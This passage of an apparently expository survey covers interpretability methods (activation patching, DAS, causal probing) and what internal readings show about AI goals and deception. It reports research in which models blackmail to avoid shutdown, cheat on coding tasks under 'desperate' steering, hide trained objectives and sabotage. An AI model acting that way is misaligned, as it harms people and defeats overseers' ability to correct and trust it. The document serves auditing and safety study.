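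Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads pass to the Name Mover Heads, including in the perceptron of layer 8, which lies between the two groups. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it gives the output that a hypothesis predicts. A perceptron has more hidden units than the residual stream has entries, so the matrix that writes its result back to the stream maps many directions among those units to zero. The researchers could therefore remove the part of the trained direction that the matrix maps to zero and patch again.

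They did the same with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. When the drop exceeds 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
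| All the perceptron's hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the perceptron direction's effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching all the hidden units at once slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect in a perceptron with random weights, which can't have learned anything about names. They expect such directions wherever an uninvolved perceptron lies between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The perceptron's input contains the signal, so some direction among its hidden units will correlate with the signal. Its output matrix can write almost anything to the stream, so some other direction will produce the desired effect.

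### A reply about the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which responds to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that such directions reflect how a network represents things, and that methods should be able to find them. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

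Their main argument is that good directions also fail the test of removing the ignored part. Everyone agrees that $H_3$ carries the number in the small network. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ overlaps with combinations of $H_2$ and $H_3$ that cancel at the output. Removing that overlap leaves $(0, -0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction loses only 60%. If the researcher instead rescales the remaining part to length 1, both directions recover the full output of 5. Either way, the test doesn't pick out the genuine direction in this network.

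Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the inputs. As $x$ varies, the ordinary activations vary along useful directions and ignored ones, so a genuine variable can easily overlap with both.

They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. In their view, a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find the variable, because they routinely see much higher rates and reached about 85% in a study of another model. They add that the percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that a modest effect is still notable for one component at one token, because four heads write the position signal and three heads read it.

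The two groups also disagree about experiments on how models recall facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts. Many of these directions changed the model's answer, although patching the whole multilayer perceptron had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may only return the answer it was trained on. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

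The reply argues well against relying on the removal test, but the GPT-2 result doesn't depend on that test alone, because patching the entire perceptron also failed. Wu and colleagues also write that swapping activations between inputs keeps the network within the states that inputs can produce. That is true when a researcher swaps all three hidden units, but not when they swap along one direction, since no input gives $(3, -2, 1)$. Whatever we call the result of that swap, it doesn't show how the network copies a number when nobody is patching it.

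### When a displaced activation misleads

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this kind of displacement more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the ordinary activations fill a disk of radius 1 around the point $(0, 0)$. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disk, about 1.41 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually leave the region of ordinary activations unless that region is a box lined up with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods moved activations measurably away from the ordinary ones: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

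Some displacements are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, a displacement $d$ with $Wd = 0$ doesn't change the layer's result, because $W(h + d) = Wh$. More broadly, Grant and colleagues count a displacement as harmless to a claim about a stretch of computation if it doesn't change the stretch's end result.

A displacement can leave the output unchanged and still alter a layer in between, so it may undermine a claim about the receiver even when it doesn't affect a claim about the output. In such a case, the receiver's response is real but may never occur on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that whether a displacement is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

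They give a worked example of a misleading case. A small circuit decides between classes A and B from four numbers $h_1$ to $h_4$, using three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two ordinary activations. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and a researcher adds it to the class B activations to turn them into class A activations.

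| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted activations give class A with the same two scores as ordinary class A activations, so the output looks normal. But the first gets its score from $u_3$, which is off for every ordinary activation. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

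A hidden pathway can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a context signal and a third class, C. Without an intervention, the circuit answers C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. After the first shift, 0.75 is enough, because $u_3$ is already on. A researcher who tested only weak context signals would conclude that the intervention only changes B to A.

As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS training, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they collect ordinary activations from inputs where the variables already have the intended values, and average them into a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty is

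$$\frac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \frac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the patched activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial network, Grant and colleagues trained with only a version of the penalty and no output term. The distance between patched and ordinary activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

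This training signal is itself an internal measurement, but it relies on a proposed algorithm to identify which inputs have the intended values. It also reduces both harmless and misleading displacement, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small displacement can still activate a hidden pathway. They do not resolve how to distinguish harmless displacement from misleading displacement.

### Whether later activations expose a hidden pathway

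In the number-copying network, a researcher could detect the patch by reading the right later state. $H_2$ is 0 on every ordinary input but −2 after the patch. The output doesn't reveal the patch, because 5 is an ordinary value for it.

Makelov and colleagues made a similar measurement in GPT-2 small. They calculated the residual stream direction that most affects which of two names the Name Mover Heads attend to, then measured the layer 8 MLP's output along it. This output hardly depended on which name came first in ordinary runs, but it depended strongly on the order after the patch.

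Comparison with ordinary runs revealed the problem. A researcher who looked only at the Name Mover Heads after the patch would probably have seen their attention move toward the wrong name, as the hypothesis predicts, and taken this as confirmation. So an internal measurement can mislead in the same way as an output measurement when the hidden pathway joins the usual route before the receiver.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this more systematically by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most of the pathways were extra units, or extra inputs to existing neurons, with thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt reached. The models therefore behaved as before until an intervention pushed an activation past a threshold. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches depended on them.

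Liu and Chen tested each method on two tasks, making a verb agree with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". They scored a method by the probability that it ranks a patch that succeeded through a planted pathway above one that succeeded without it, where 0.5 is chance. Two measures of how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones, both taken where the patch was applied, scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Patches that used the planted pathway were often closer to ordinary activations than patches that succeeded without it. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathway lets a small change tip the decision, while success without it often needs a larger change.

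Measuring how unusual the later perceptrons' activations were worked better, with scores of 0.57 to 0.94 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ordinary range. The best method combined this kind of reading with another intervention. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron in ordinary runs that gave the same answer, forced every neuron back into its range during the patched run, and measured how much of the decision disappeared:

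$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical } |D| \text{ in ordinary runs}}$$

Here $D$ is the logit difference after the patch and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is its value with the neurons clamped back into range. If the patch gives a difference of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and 3 is typical, the score is 1. This method reached 0.82 to 1.00 on the same pathways.

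Later activations contained information that the patched activation and the answer did not, which supports measuring internally. But the best method also needed the output, both to choose the ordinary runs for comparison and to measure the effect of the clamping. The planted pathways also suited the method, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. When they spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its ordinary range, so that only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar ordinary ones raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B the score stayed at chance.

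**Searching for a direction makes the problem worse.** On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes depended on them. In GPT-2 small, a training penalty on unusual later activations cut this share from almost all to under 5%, and patches still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. The penalty worked much less well when they barred DAS from the directions the model normally uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes still used the hidden pathway.

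Hidden pathways seem rarer in models without planted ones. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% for verb agreement when DAS could not use the main directions. This test would catch 80% to 94% of successes through the more visible planted pathways but at most 2.6% of those through unusual combinations, so it gives little evidence of how common such combinations are.

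### Using one internal reading to check another

Suppose a researcher changes an activation to make it represent a plural subject instead of a singular one. Before drawing conclusions from the model's response, they want to know whether the subject's number changed and everything else stayed the same. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use separate probes to check this. Their method uses an internal measurement to evaluate an internal change, so the dispute over internal measurement applies directly to it.

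Canby and colleagues studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property is whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, which determines the verb. The other property is whether the noun just before the blank, "keys", is singular or plural, which should not affect the verb. They took the labels from the grammar of more than a million Wikipedia sentences, not from BERT's answers. They trained the checking probes on different sentences from those used to build the interventions, and balanced the data so that one noun's number did not predict the other's.

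They call an intervention complete if the checking probe is now sure of the new value, and score this as

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

where $\hat P$ is the probe's prediction after the intervention, $P^*$ is the intended one, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 when the goal is 1, completeness is 0.9. When an intervention tries to erase a property instead, the goal is equal probabilities, and they rescale the formula.

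Selectivity is higher the less the probe's reading of the other property changes, relative to the most it could change. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it has changed by half of the most it could, so selectivity is 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer.

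| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Takes one step that changes a nonlinear probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Combines several attacks on a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Takes many small steps against a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
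| INLP | Erases directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a small set of directions through adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method scored well on both completeness and selectivity, and stronger settings usually made an intervention more complete but less selective. The three methods that attack nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

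All these scores depend on the checking probes. On ordinary activations, the probes were right 99.4% of the time about the subject and 88.4% about the other noun. But they were trained only on ordinary activations, and an intervention designed to change one probe's prediction may also change another's without changing what BERT represents.

Canby and colleagues acknowledge this problem for methods that erase a property. No English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so there are no natural examples to train a probe on. They suggest this may explain the low completeness of INLP and RLACE. They think changing one value to another is safer, because "boy" has a real counterpart in "boys". However, an activation pushed toward "boys" may still differ from any activation that a sentence with "boys" produces.

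They also compared the probe results with BERT's answers, which were right 98.6% of the time without intervention. More complete and reliable interventions generally changed more answers, and AlterRep made nearly all of them wrong. This agreement suggests that the probes detected something BERT uses. It is weaker evidence for selectivity, because the strongest settings of the attacks on nonlinear probes also made BERT fail while doing more damage to the other property.

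*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) reverses the earlier roles of probe and output. It builds the intervention from the model's own logits, moving the activation in the direction that raises the logit of "are" relative to that of "is", and then uses probes to score the intervention's completeness and selectivity. The method was more reliable than earlier ones in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. Because the researchers choose the direction for its effect on the output, a changed answer is little evidence that they found the subject's number. The evidence for that has to come from the probes, so it depends on whether the probes' labels still hold after the intervention.

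### Checks that reduce the risk

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because every earlier component has to act through it and so cannot bypass the patch. The direction they patched there kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the Name Mover Heads' queries ignore, and they showed that the S-Inhibition Heads write to this direction in ordinary runs. This check still assumes that the new value along the direction is compatible with the rest of the stream.

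Researchers can also patch activations between real, similar prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this tends to disturb a model less than setting activations to zero or to an average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the distance between the two prompts' activations limits the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. But prompts that are too similar can hide part of a mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped only the two names in sentences about Mary and John, all four Induction Heads in GPT-2 small dropped out of the top 26 heads. One of them had ranked second when they used three unrelated names. Researchers who use similar prompts therefore assume that the prompts differ in everything that matters to the claim.

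Another check is to patch in both directions and compare the results. In a verb agreement task where the prompts differed by one word, the two rankings of heads correlated at 0.996. With unrelated names in the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.509. A large difference between the two results is a sign of strong interaction, but a small one doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. In the number-copying network, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5 and patching from 1 into 5 gives 1, so the misleading activation direction passes this check perfectly.

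That direction would also pass a test on new inputs, since it works for every pair of numbers. Such a test would detect the overfitting that Wu and colleagues worry about, and testing in several contexts can reveal the delayed effects that Grant and colleagues describe. But researchers can't test every context, so they have to assume that the untested ones are similar.

The remaining check is to compare activations in the altered run with those in ordinary runs, either by looking for active units that are normally silent or by clamping later neurons to their usual range. In both small examples, this reveals hidden pathways that don't show up in the output. It assumes that the ordinary runs cover the network's normal states and that an abnormal state will show up in something the researcher measures. Clamping can also mislead because later components may compensate for it, making the patch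 seem more or less dependent on unusual activity than it is.

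## What internal measurements add to claims about an AI system's goals

A claim about a system's goal is a claim about what it would do across many situations. Researchers can test whether GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name by generating thousands of sentences of one type. To test whether an AI assistant wants to avoid being shut down, they would need to know what it would do if it could stop the shutdown, if nobody were watching, or if it had to harm someone to succeed. Researchers often can't create such situations safely, and a capable model may recognize an imitation as a test. Internal measurements would therefore be especially useful for claims about goals, but these are also the claims for which it is hardest to check whether a measurement is labeled correctly.

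### Why behavior leaves goals open

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that assuming so helps us predict its behavior. We can often guess a system's beliefs, goals or actions if we know the other two. We can be fairly sure that an animal wants food and safety, so we can learn something about its beliefs from its actions. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In a plain conversation it also only produces text, so we can't see whether its actions contradict its words.

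An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal. Barez and colleagues conclude that safety training and adversarial testing, which both work on behavior, are not robust to a model that only appears aligned.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to help with the problem of ability. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that had no use. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward it. These moves alone don't show whether the model was pursuing the key or had misunderstood the task.

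Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to recover the positions of the agent and the goal from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's moves broadly fit that map. Researchers can therefore compare a move with both the goal's actual position and the position the model represented. Suppose the goal is to the left, but the probe places it to the right and the model moves right. The model then looks like it is trying to reach the goal but is mistaken about where it is. The labels for the probes came from the grid, not from the model's answers. But the researchers had stated the goal in the prompt, and the probes measured where the model represented it, not whether the model was pursuing it.

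### The "desperation" features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes Goel and colleagues' finding that downstream connections modestly improve the ranking of look-alike features. It also includes an example that is closer to a claim about goals. The example uses a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could threaten to reveal to save itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the situation as a test and refuses to make the threat.

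The researchers found several features related to desperation that seemed alike, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they made more likely. Only one had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features about discussing it. When the researchers amplified the features during the test, only that one made the model resort to blackmail.

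| Step | What the researchers examined | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collect similar features | The texts that activate each feature and the words it favors | Internal |
| Tell them apart | The later features each one connects to, using weights and shared activity | Internal |
| Test the difference | Whether the model blackmails when they amplify each feature | Behavioral |

The internal evidence singled out one feature from several that the usual descriptions could not distinguish. This evidence relied on labels for the later features, including a fine distinction between describing a willingness to act and acting on it. The blackmail test then supported that interpretation, but only in this one example.

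The result shows that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail, but not that Haiku 4.5 has a goal of preserving itself, since the model refused without steering. To support that claim, researchers would want to see the feature activate without steering in situations where the model then acts to protect itself.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, provide evidence closer to this. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories whose characters felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text. The label "desperate" therefore came from the emotion the researchers requested, although the model wrote the stories. The researchers read a sample of the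 stories to check them. On unrelated documents, each resulting direction was most active on passages about its emotion. The "afraid" direction was also more active when a user reported taking a more dangerous dose of a painkiller in an otherwise identical message.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a blackmail test on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The "desperate" direction became much more active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided to blackmail. Across a set of similar scenarios, this version blackmailed 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

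Activity in the "desperate" direction is not a measurement of the model's goals. The direction was also active while the model read desperate emails from other people in the scenario. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. Anyone using the direction as an alarm would have to work out each time whose desperation had activated it.

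The research also shows that an internal reading could reveal something missing from the text a model writes. In coding tasks that the model could not solve honestly, steering with "desperate" made it cheat more often. Sometimes its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of the state pushing it to cheat. But the researchers counted how often the model cheated to learn that this state promotes cheating.

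### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

To test whether an audit can uncover a goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained it on fictional documents describing biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them.

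The model also began to exploit biases that it had read about but never practiced exploiting. For example, after writing a poem, it added a rhyme about the poem. This was behavioral evidence that the model had a general aim of pleasing reward models, since separately learned habits would not have included the new ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors who had not been told about the objective detected it.

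Anthropic researchers also looked for the objective in the model's features. They trained their feature dictionary on ordinary text and the fictional documents, but not on the conversations in which the model had practiced exploiting the biases. One feature was active almost only on text about the fictional research. Yet it was active in all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers formatted as conversations between a person and an assistant, and in only one of the 100 without that formatting.

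The researchers labeled the feature using documents they had put into the training data, so they didn't need the model's answers to learn what it was about. Internal measurements then showed that the model represents these biases whenever it acts as the assistant, even when none is relevant to the question. Suppressing features related to the biases also changed the model's outputs. The chance of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%, and the share of answers about law schools that ended with advice to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%.

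The features also helped distinguish a goal from a habit. The model had practiced recommending chocolate in recipes, and when someone asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from features that respond to recipes in general, and only a little from the features about reward models. The practice seems to have left a habit that works mostly without the objective. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the objective also had an effect. The answer alone could not have shown that both the habit and the objective contributed.

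People can't audit the same model again once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the task to AI agents. Their agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the model's objective 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success. In one run, internal evidence led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. The researchers caution that they developed the agent on this same task, so the results may not carry over to other models.

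Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or deferring to users who are wrong, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with different tools. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

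Tools that read or altered activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behavior. For models trained on documents about the behavior, with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained with the same method on example conversations. For models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

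Internal tools could still give useful leads. In one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs without tools and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features about regulation and AI governance, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy. But writing many openings for the model to continue worked in 15 runs.

These results compare the methods on behaviors that the models show. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model displayed its behavior in scenarios designed to bring it out, so an auditor who asked the right question could find it. The comparison provides little evidence about a goal that has no effect on any test the auditor can run. They mention another auditing game, in which talking to the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues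 (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

### Deception probes and their labels

A model that pursued a hidden goal would probably have to deceive people about it, so a reliable deception probe could warn of goals that behavior doesn't reveal. But researchers can trust such a probe only if they have correctly labeled the honest and deceptive responses used to train and test it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something.

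An animal or a model can mislead others without planning to. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was rewarded for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. Its summaries would look the same whether it was concealing its bias from the monitor or had acquired a habit of criticizing some nationalities.

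Role-play also makes a model's intent harder to judge. In one test, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents who must answer the US president's questions about a security breach. When Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, it added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who would write prompts like these, it usually named AI researchers. The statement is easy to label as false, but it is unclear whether the model was trying to fool anyone.

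A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt changed its belief about its identity. If so, a researcher who labeled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be using an honest answer to train the probe to detect lies.

Smith and colleagues also consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could take labels from the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, but they would then label any deception missing from that reasoning as honest, and a probe might learn to detect only deception that the model writes out. Researchers could train a model to hold a false belief, but they would have to use the same uncertain methods to check whether the training worked. Probes trained on simple cases may well generalize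 to strategic deception, but nobody can currently test whether they do. Smith and colleagues link this lack of a test to Greenblatt's argument about persuading people, because a company would need evidence that a detector works before pausing a deployment based on its results.

Probes from 2026 work well on some tests but leave the question about labels open. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Another probe, built on one family of models, also worked on two other families. But all the models were small and had been told to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for particular types of deception. The probe for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases, perhaps because the probes partly detect something that many types share.

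*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on role-play and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance, using datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and others published in 2025. GPT-4o labeled each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. The labels were therefore based on outputs, and the dropped responses may have included the cases that most worry Smith and colleagues.

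A probe can do well on its training examples and still have the wrong label. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish, but no example in the training text could settle whether to label that neuron "doctor" or "male". Similarly, if every lie in a probe's training data is an instructed lie, the probe might detect deception or only obedience to an instruction to say something false.

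Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a way to get better labels. Suppose a machine tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and won't admit it, which looks deceitful, but nothing in the machine selects the lie for its effect. Shkolnikov therefore compares a model's false denials of illegal trades it made, which protect the gains, with its false admissions of trades it didn't make, which protect nothing. If the model prefers the false denials, that is evidence that its answers depend on what misleading someone would achieve.

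This test uses the model's scores for the possible answers before it picks one, because random sampling can produce a lie that the model had scored as unlikely. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, some deceptive-looking behavior occurred without the proposed mechanism. In other cases, the other party's knowledge could affect a model's preference for deceiving. Even then, the objective may come from the prompt, and a model prompted to play a greedy trader may not have that goal in other contexts.

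### What a reading is worth when behavior can't help

Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that it would behave the same in every test they can run whether or not it has one. Behavioral tests then give them no reason to change that estimate.

The researchers also have an internal reading, such as a probe's alarm. If its label holds for this model, the reading appears with probability 0.9 when the model has the goal and 0.1 when it does not. If the label fails, the reading appears with probability 0.5 either way. If $q$ is the probability that the label holds, the likelihood ratio is

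$$\frac{0.9q + 0.5(1-q)}{0.1q + 0.5(1-q)}$$

The reading multiplies the odds that the model has the goal by this ratio. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. With $q = 0.5$, the ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or 2.33, so the odds become 2.33 to 9, a probability of 21%. The last column gives the probability when the reading does not appear.

| Probability that the label holds | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes, if the reading appears | 10% becomes, if it does not |
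|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 21% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The reading can therefore be evidence about a goal when behavior gives none, as people who favor internal measurements hold. But its strength depends on $q$, which researchers usually estimate from behavior, as the postponement view holds. For example, they might plant goals in 50 models, confirm the goals from the models' behavior, and find that the label holds in 45. If they use $q = 0.9$ for the new model, the likelihood ratio is 6.1 and the probability rises from 10% to 41%.

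The 0.9 comes from models whose goals showed in their behavior. For a model whose behavior doesn't reveal its goals, the researchers have to assume that the label holds as often. Sheshadri and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because changing how they trained the hidden behavior made some internal tools hinder instead of help. If the right value for the new model is 0.5, the reading raises the probability only to 21%.

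Researchers can also support a label with evidence other than outputs, as when the fictional documents showed what the reward-model feature was about. Such evidence can raise $q$ if they can search the model's training data. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to pursue a goal. Anthropic's researchers learned that by suppressing the features and reading the model's answers.

The calculation also assumes that the label is as likely to hold in a model with the goal as in one without it. Training that teaches a model to hide its goal might also change the activations the probe reads. Suppose the label holds with probability 0.9 in models without the goal but only 0.3 in models with it. If the alarm stays silent, the 10% falls to 4.7%, compared with 1.8% if the probability were 0.9 in both. The researchers could measure this difference only in models they already knew to have the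 goal.
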